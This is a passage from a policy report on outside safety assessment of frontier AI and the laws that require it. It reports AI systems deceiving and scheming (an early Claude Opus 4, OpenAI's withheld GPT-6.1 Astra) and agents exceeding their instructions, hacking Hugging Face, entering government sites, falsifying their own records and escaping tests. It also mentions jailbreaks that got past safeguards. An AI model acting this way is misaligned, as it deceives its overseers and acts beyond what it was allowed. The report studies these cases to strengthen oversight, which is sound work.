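| Adverse findings that met set criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a documented company response | 25 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 |

The researchers used frontier developers' own public safety frameworks to judge whether a finding pointed to a credible hazard, so developers can't easily dismiss the 211 adverse findings as concerns only outsiders have.

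A company counted as having responded only if it had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The mitigation also had to be proportionate to the risk, which is partly a matter of judgement. A promise to take the matter seriously would not count, and neither would a blog post announcing better filters without mentioning the finding.

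By this definition, companies had not responded to 154 of the 179 significant-risk findings, or 86%. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

### Do companies fix problems quietly?

Companies may fix problems without announcing it, since an announcement can show attackers where to look or give plaintiffs useful evidence. A developer may also make one broad improvement that addresses many findings and not mention any of them.

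The study can't distinguish a quiet fix from no fix. If companies quietly fixed half of the 154 findings, they acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%. To have acted on 90%, they would need to have quietly fixed 136 of the 154, or 88%. So quiet fixes could explain much of the 86%, but the overall record would be good only if companies had quietly fixed nearly all of the 154 findings.

Some of the sample's other weaknesses make companies look worse than they are. If an assessor privately reports a flaw and the developer fixes it before release, the flaw may never appear in a public report. Companies also had only a few months to respond to findings published in the summer of 2026. But an announced fix doesn't necessarily work, so some of the 25 documented responses may have left the hazard in place.

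Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) includes ratings of five companies on whether they had a mechanism for feeding red-team findings into their risk models. Four scored 10% and the fifth scored zero. All five scored zero on committing not to interfere with third parties' findings. The scores date from July 2025, and if the raters relied on public documents, they would have missed private procedures.

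Someone could test the objection by drawing forty of the 154 findings at random and repeating the original tests on the companies' current models. If most of the flaws were gone, the public would have less to worry about, whether or not the findings prompted the fixes. Until then, the 86% is best read as the share of serious findings for which outsiders have no company account of a specific repair. Casper and colleagues likewise conclude only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses. Casper has long argued for stronger outside scrutiny, but the case for it doesn't require that companies did nothing. If they are fixing these problems, a duty to report the fixes would add little work.

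### Findings that changed a model

Some outside findings have led to changes. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic said much of the behaviour occurred because that version was too willing to follow harmful instructions, a problem it reported having largely corrected before release.

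The same year, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other sites. OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways past its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes or further training of the filters. After government testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges in code, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack instead of blocking the one example.

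In all these cases, the developer cooperated and the assessors found a specific problem that its engineers could reproduce. The assessors could also test early enough for the result to be useful. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking. The repairs were much cheaper than cancelling a product. Most of these accounts come from the developers, who have more reason to publicise a finding they fixed quickly than one they ignored.

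Actual damage seems to lead to broader changes. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI extended monitoring to most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. In August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed OpenAI's concern about growing risks to the attack and to preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company confirmed in September that the model had reached that level and required stronger safeguards before release. AISI later published tests that supported OpenAI's conclusion, which the company had already acted on.

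### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's best-known decision to withhold a model also followed internal tests. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that these problems emerged in internal testing.

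OpenAI was already under pressure. Twelve days earlier, it had disclosed six new safety incidents and begun introducing an internal process for reporting such problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). It had then paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) also reports that the model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, which was useful, but OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

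Unlike most outsiders, internal testers can test a model for weeks before anyone has promised it to customers, and report their results directly to the people who decide on its release. The developer is also likely to trust its own staff's results more, and can't easily blame them on an outsider's poor setup. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models, and found that 68% were internal.

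Comparing this one decision with the 86% figure doesn't show that internal findings work better, because a cancelled launch makes the news, while a decision to ignore an internal warning may never become public. Some internal rules are also flexible. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a rule at xAI, the developer of Grok, against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. It argued that the threshold did not apply to coding models.

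OpenAI deserves credit for giving up a planned launch. But outsiders don't know exactly what standard it applied, and the company could have set a lower one. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks later. An assessor would need results for both models on the same tests to judge whether OpenAI had corrected the deception or relaxed its standard.

### How an audit regulator handles bad results

American audit regulation has a more reliable procedure. The PCAOB, which oversees the firms that audit listed companies, sends a firm a draft of its inspection report and normally gives it 30 days to reply. Its May 2026 report on the accounting firm Grant Thornton (PCAOB, 2026) lists audits in which the firm had not properly supported its opinion. The report covers other breaches, independence, and quality control separately, and reproduces the firm's response in an appendix.

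The board promptly publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, without naming the audited companies. But by law, it must keep criticisms of the firm's quality control secret for a year, and it can publish them only if the firm fails to correct them to the board's satisfaction. The PCAOB's *Illustrative example of modernized inspection report* therefore includes an appendix, labeled "non-public", of detailed quality-control observations.

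Keeping the finding secret for a year gives the firm a strong reason to fix its procedures, because doing so can spare it embarrassment. The board decides whether the correction is good enough, and if the firm disagrees, it can ask the federal securities regulator to review the decision.

A written response need not take long. On 17 July 2025 the inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an internal watchdog, sent managers a draft audit with three recommendations. They replied 29 days later, agreeing to them and setting out corrective actions with timeframes. The SEC Office of Inspector General (2025) published the reply with the final report, so anyone can check whether the managers did what they promised.

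### A binding procedure for AI

Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal rules for response, verification and follow-up could make companies' responses more consistent. Suppose an assessor finds a universal jailbreak in a popular model on 1 March. A binding procedure might run as follows:

1. On 1 March the assessor sends the evidence to the developer and the regulator, with a grade for how urgent the danger is.
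2. By 3 March the developer blocks the known attack or restricts access to the affected abilities.
3. By 31 March the developer accepts or disputes the finding in writing. If it accepts, it names the repair, the date and the executive responsible.
4. By 30 April an assessor whom the developer did not choose tests the repair.
5. If the repair fails or the developer misses a deadline, the regulator decides within two weeks whether to restrict the model. An independent panel hears disputes, but the emergency restriction stays in force meanwhile.
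6. The regulator publishes the finding, the response and the result of the retest, leaving out instructions that would help an attacker.

The deadline for fixing a problem should depend on the hazard. Two days is reasonable for a jailbreak that people are already using, but a developer may need months of retraining to correct a bias against older job applicants. The PCAOB gives audit firms a year to fix quality-control problems before it makes them public, but many AI models would be replaced before a year was up.

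Developers often replace their models. If a finding applies only to the version the assessor tested, the developer can close it by releasing a successor with the same fault. The finding should therefore stay open for every later model in the same family until one passes the retest.

The retest also has to include prompts the developer has not seen. If an assessor found the flaw with 50 prompts and handed over all of them, the developer could train the model to refuse only those 50. The assessor could instead hand over 25 and keep the other 25 for the retest. If the retrained model refused the first 25 but answered ten of the others, the flaw would not be fixed.

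Someone other than the developer has to decide when a finding is closed. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that frontier companies currently control most of the process, largely including even the interpretation of results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving assessors employee-like access, with which they could check a repair while the company's engineers were making it. OpenAI has begun a pilot of embedded assessments with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes and timing publication. These protocols are voluntary, but a regulator could make the parts that work mandatory.

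Developers would object, sometimes rightly, that deadlines encourage hasty repairs. For example, a crude filter added in two days might block thousands of legitimate medical questions. The procedure should let a developer replace an emergency measure with a more precise one that passes the same retest.

A strict procedure would also give developers a stronger reason to hire lenient assessors, so it would work much better if someone other than the developer chose the assessor.

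### When a clean report makes people less safe

A report with no adverse findings triggers no deadline or retest, but it can greatly change behaviour. For example, a hospital may let an approved model order medicines without a pharmacist's check, or a regulator may move its staff to another developer.

The effect depends on how good the test was. If a share *p* of models have a dangerous flaw, and a test finds the flaw with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model with a clean report is still flawed is

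*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose 10% of models are flawed. If a model passes a weak test that finds 30% of flaws, the chance that it is flawed falls to 7.2%. If it passes a strong test that finds 90%, the chance falls to 1.1%. If customers respond to the weak test by using the model twice as much, and the harm from a flaw rises in proportion, expected harm is 44% higher than if nobody had tested the model. After the strong test, they could use it nine times as much and expected harm would still be slightly lower than without testing. The public rarely knows what share of flaws a test finds, so the two clean reports may seem equally reassuring.

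The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessment could miss the most important sources of risk and do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, a developer could cite a clean report in court as evidence that it was careful, even if the assessor never looked for the fault that caused the harm.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes a more radical objection, that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies. The essay argues that when experts warn of human extinction but can't agree on how to make advanced AI safe, caution is reasonable and companies should have to prove that their models are safe. Once evaluations become the normal way to control AI, it argues, outsiders have to prove that a model is dangerous, often in a few days and with limited access, and the developer can go ahead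 if they can't.

This is a good argument against treating a clean test as permission to release a model, but it is less persuasive against testing itself, because in most places developers can already release a model without proving that it is safe, and still could if every evaluator shut down. A law could require outside tests and also require the developer to show that its safeguards are adequate, even if no assessor has found a fault.

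Assessors can reduce false confidence by describing exactly what they tried. "We found no universal jailbreak in 200 hours of attempts by six people" is harder to misuse than "the safeguards are effective". Like auditors, they should state what they left out and when their conclusion expires. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) concluded that evaluations alone can't establish that a model is safe in real conditions, and recommended combining them with incident reporting and monitoring after release. A hospital that has read a report with no adverse findings should therefore keep the pharmacist's check until it has its own evidence of how the model performs on its patients.

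## Laws and public bodies that now require or carry out assessment

In most countries, a developer can release a frontier model without showing it to anyone outside the company. By December 2026 a few governments had begun to change this. The EU expects outside evaluation of the most capable models, but mainly through a voluntary code. Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly audits from 2028. British and American institutes test models by agreement with developers, and Chinese regulators screen chatbots before the public can use them.

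### The EU's duty to use outside evaluators

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing. The article doesn't specify who must do the testing. The Code of Practice, published by the European Commission, requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk before release, in addition to their own tests.

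The developer appoints the evaluators, who must know the risk well, have experience in testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect the developer's commercial secrets. In June 2026 the AI Office was still working out how independent and qualified they should be, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the question.

The Code has two exceptions. One is for a "similarly safe or safer" model, such as a smaller and cheaper version of a model the developer already sells. The developer may skip the outside evaluation if it can show three things about the new model:

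1. It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin, on up-to-date tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk.
3. No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

This exception applies to each risk separately, so a new model that is better at hacking but no better at biology could need outside evaluators for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

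The older model may never have had an outside evaluation, because any model on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference if there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This matters less as models improve, since a new model that clearly outscores one from 2025 can't use the exception. Gradual change is a bigger worry, because the Code lets developers disregard minor increases in capability and doesn't clearly stop an exempt model from becoming the reference for the next one. Ten successive increases of 2%, for example, would compound to about 22%.

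The other exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. With so few assessors, some such exception is unavoidable. But the developer judges who is qualified, so it could reject a strict evaluator and then report that it had found nobody. The AI Office would have to examine the rejected applications to detect this.

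According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Code binds only its signatories, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In May 2026, Meta was the most prominent developer that had not signed. A developer that has not signed must still comply with Article 55 and can expect more questions from the Commission, but it has not promised to use outside evaluators.

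### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had three main powers over developers of general-purpose models:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or its scientific advisers have warned of a systemic risk.
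3. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A developer can sometimes end a case by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

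The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules for evaluations, which go further than most voluntary agreements. The Commission may ask for a model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which helps keep test questions secret.

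When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with developers, and any contracts the expert has had with them over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to the expert but has no veto. The developer therefore can't choose the assessor or narrow the questions, whereas OpenAI could when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

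If the Commission finds an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage, it may temporarily keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings. Otherwise, a developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

### The Scientific Panel

A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can warn it about systemic risks. The European Commission announced their appointment on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve for two years, and no country may have more than three nationals on the panel, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

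A simple majority of the scientific panel can issue a formal alert, which allows the Commission to use its powers to seek information, evaluate a model and request measures. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a third of the members can also authorise a request for information. If all 60 seats are filled, 20 members could therefore authorise a request that most of the others thought unnecessary.

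The Commission may appoint panel members, without an open call, to evaluate a model. This is quick, but the panel and the developers recruit from the same small field. The panel's members include Miles Brundage of AVERI and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research. Since Apollo works with OpenAI, Hobbhahn could have a conflict of interest if appointed to evaluate an OpenAI model.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Before the new powers took effect, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

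### The first requests and investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

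The Commission has since focused on agents that escaped from tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get their models under control and mentioned the power to recall them. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. On 14 October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

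Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked into outside organisations. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

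The outcome of the investigation may depend on whether the incidents are exempt from the AI Act, which doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that they are exempt. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but it is unclear whether an agent that breaks out of a closed test has legally entered those conditions.

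If the lawyers are right, the Commission could demand the weights of a model on sale in Europe but might have no authority over a more dangerous one that the developer uses only internally. The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92, a recall or a fine, so its strongest powers remain untested.

### Which high-risk systems need a notified body

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems rely much less on outside assessors. The table shows who must check each kind of system before sale. It is based on the European Commission's page on Article 43, with the new dates taken from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

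| Kind of system | Who checks it | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The developer, if it has fully applied the official technical standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| The other seven listed areas, including hiring, education and credit | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

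A developer of a biometric system may assess the system itself only if suitable technical standards exist and the developer has followed them. If the standards are late, the developer must go to a notified body. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public supervisory authority assesses it instead of a private notified body.

The EU postponed all these duties in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect in July 2026. The European Commission had cited the late standards and the slow designation of national authorities and assessment bodies. Europe had already had a similar problem with medical devices, when the law required more certificates than the available bodies could issue.

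The Omnibus is meant to make more assessment bodies available sooner. Under the text published by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that wants to assess AI in several kinds of product can submit a single application where the product laws allow it. Bodies that already certify products can reuse their existing documents. Assessments of AI in a product must now also cover the developer's quality management system.

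The same law narrows the high-risk category. A feature that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A product doesn't become high-risk if it needs an outside check only because it might cause radio interference.

Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. A hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Developers therefore have an incentive to release products before the deadline and then avoid major changes, even those that would make the products safer.

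### Illinois's audit law, clause by clause

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it is now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

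Section 5 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The audit duty applies to developers of such models whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. It would not cover a start-up with a powerful model but few sales, or a large company that trained an equally capable model with computing power below the threshold.

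The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition would not cover forty employers rejecting the same applicants, however many people they harmed.

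From 2028, Section 10 requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover risks from models the developer uses internally, which the EU's research exemption may exclude. The developer must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first passes the revenue threshold, whichever is later. Once a year, the developer must hire an outside auditor to check its compliance with Section 10. The auditor must have proven competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier AI safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

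These independence rules are weak. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and nothing requires it to change auditors. The law also doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether Accenture, a large customer and paid partner of Anthropic, could audit Anthropic.

The access rules are stronger. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

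The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe the methods used, list the auditors and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the full report within 30 days of receiving it.

The state agency and the attorney general also receive a redacted copy, and the audit clause gives them no right to the full one. A developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These are good reasons to keep information from the public, but poor reasons to keep it from the officials who enforce the law. For example, a developer would be entitled to black out a serious weakness in its own security.

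Section 15 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack might have qualified on this ground because some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their own records, though a lawyer could dispute whether those small experiments met the test.

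Section 17 lets developers comply with a federal law instead if that law is at least roughly as strict and also requires independent audits. Section 18 makes the large developers share the state's administrative costs. Section 20 protects employees who report serious dangers to the state, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It doesn't list the outside auditor among the recipients, which is odd because the law depends on auditors learning what employees know.

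Under Section 25, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer can be penalized for failing to have an audit or for breaking its own framework. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of that revenue, and the EU's maximum fine would be 200 times as large. Such a company may worry more about the publicity from a bad audit than about the penalty.

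### Other states

California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI, but neither requires an audit, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. OpenAI has endorsed the shared state approach as the basis for a national standard.

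Two other California bills deal with the assessors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers could have used it as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Illinois has no such register, so its developers will have to judge for themselves whether an auditor is competent. Virginia's HB 797 also concerned independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check AI with a state's approval.

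### Agreements and bills in Washington

The US federal government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its first agreements, signed in August 2024 when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, gave it access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can't block a release.

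CAISI can test some models without an agreement. In 2025 it evaluated models with downloadable weights from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models it tested. Open weights give assessors deep access to a model without the developer's permission, but CAISI had no comparable access to information about DeepSeek's training methods or internal test results.

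The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further. It would require developers of the most powerful models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Developers could not release a model without complying, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for violations.

A more recent bill, from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. It would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

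Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

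The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and Anthropic's draft differ most in who has to act before a release. The senators' bill would require the developer to go through government testing first, while Anthropic's draft would let the developer go ahead unless the government won in court. Winning would be difficult when a harm builds up slowly, because the government would have to prove that the harm was both imminent and catastrophic.

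Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. If Congress cancelled Illinois's audit requirement without creating a federal one, the first audit of the state's developers might never take place. Any bill Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

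Britain's AISI, which began work in 2023, has tested more frontier models in public view than most regulators, but it depends on agreements with developers. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. No British law requires developers to submit models, so Anthropic was free to release Claude Mythos 5.1 without doing so.

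AISI can change its tests quickly because it doesn't have to defend each one as a legal requirement, and developers may speak more openly to a body that can't fine them. But AISI can't make a developer fix the problems it finds, and the developers that cooperate least may receive the least scrutiny. The EU has broad legal powers but less experience of testing.

### China and other Asian countries

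Since August 2023, China has required security assessments of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that includes most general chatbots. Under technical requirements issued in 2024, the developer may assess the service itself or hire an outside firm. The developer then submits the results to the local office of the internet regulator, which tests the service before registering it.

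China's required tests mostly concern content. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 questions on subjects such as subversion, discrimination and commercial secrets. People check a random sample of at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. A service could pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000, so this test would reveal little about a rare but catastrophic failure. Chinese regulators have more control over releases than their Western counterparts, but much of the testing they require serves censorship and consumer protection.

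South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks and report the results to the government. Companies offering "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care and hiring, must try to obtain outside certification but are not required to succeed. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires certification by a recognised body for certain high-risk systems on a government list. Developers of other high-risk systems may assess their own systems.

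Japan and Singapore rely on voluntary testing. Japan's AI safety institute publishes guidance on evaluation, and the country's 2025 AI law contains no penalties. In a 2025 pilot, Singapore matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot examined finished products in places such as hospitals and banks, where many failures arise from how an organisation connects a model to its own data.

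### The main regimes compared

| Regime | Who is covered | What is assessed | By whom | When | What becomes public | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | Each systemic risk of a model | Outside evaluators chosen by the developer, with two exceptions | Before release and after important changes | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breaching the Act |
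| EU Commission evaluations | Developers of general-purpose models | Compliance and systemic risk | The Commission or its experts | When information is insufficient or the panel issues an alert | No general duty to publish | The same fine; restriction or recall |
| EU high-risk rules | Developers of high-risk systems | The system, its documents and quality management | The developer; a notified body for some biometrics and products | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A database entry for most listed uses | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
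| Illinois | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with Section 10 | An auditor chosen by the developer | Yearly from 2028 | A summary and a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Catastrophic risk | The developer, which must disclose any outside help | Before or at release, since January 2026 | The framework and summaries of assessments | $1 million per violation |
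| US CAISI | Developers with agreements; openly available models | Capabilities and security | Government staff | Before or after release | Selected results | None |
| UK AISI | Developers that cooperate; openly available models | Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards | Government staff | Before or after release | Selected results | None |
| China | Public generative services that could influence opinion | Mostly content | The developer or a hired firm, then the regulator | Before launch | A list of registered services | Refusal of registration or suspension |
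| South Korea | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Risks over the model's life | The developer | Since January 2026 | No general duty to publish; results go to the government | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

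## Dividing the work among institutions

Governments have divided the work of assessment differently. China's internet regulator tests chatbots itself, while Illinois will rely on private auditors that developers hire. Most proposals for a permanent arrangement follow one of five designs or combine several.

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who inspects | Who can stop a release | Who answers for a mistake |
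|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency | The legislature or the agency | The agency's staff | The agency, if the law allows it | Ministers, politically; the developer, in court |
| Licensed private auditors | The state, or a private board it supervises | A licensed firm | A regulator or court | The developer; the auditor may lose its licence |
| Independent verification organisations | The state sets the outcome, the organisation picks the tests | The organisation | A regulator or court | The organisation may lose its licence; the developer has some legal protection |
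| Insurers | The insurer, in the terms of its policy | The insurer or a firm it hires | Nobody, but the insurer can refuse cover | The insurer, up to the policy limit |
| International body | Member states | The body's inspectors | Member states | Hardly anyone, since such bodies usually have immunity from lawsuits |

In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, published its conditions for effective assessment. It warned that a poorly designed scheme may overlook major risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or shield AI companies. Each of the five designs is prone to at least one of these failures.

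### A public agency

Drug regulation is the usual precedent for a public agency. A Tech Policy Press critique of White House plans to vet AI models contrasts drug companies, which must run clinical trials under a framework from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with AI companies, which decide for themselves whether their systems are safe. But drug companies run and pay for their own trials, and the FDA examines the results, so the precedent better supports an agency that reviews evidence than one that produces it. An agency that tested models itself would be more like AISI with legal powers. It would have no clients to please and could issue an order within days of a bad result.

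A government agency's main weakness as an assessor is political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have constrained the independence and expertise of American agencies. One, *Loper Bright*, ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and another, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to dismiss members of an independent commission. An official whom the president can dismiss may hesitate to block a model from a company the president favours.

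The Federation's remedy is a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, fund them from an industry fee and assign them to audits. Officials would choose the auditor but not write the report, which would make it harder for a politician to influence a particular verdict. But the fee would be optional, so a developer that expected a bad verdict could decline to join.

### Licensed private auditors

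*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for private auditors partly because governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do all the work. California's law on frontier AI divides the work in a similar way, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). Developers design their own safety practices because they hold much of the technical knowledge, and public bodies verify their claims. A licensed auditor could do much of that verification for the state.

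An auditor can report a danger but can't remove it. CDT's Miranda Bogen, who used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The most important such tool is a regulator that can act on an auditor's report. In late November 2026, California's governor asked for action within 30 days on proposals to give the state emergency power to shut down AI systems.

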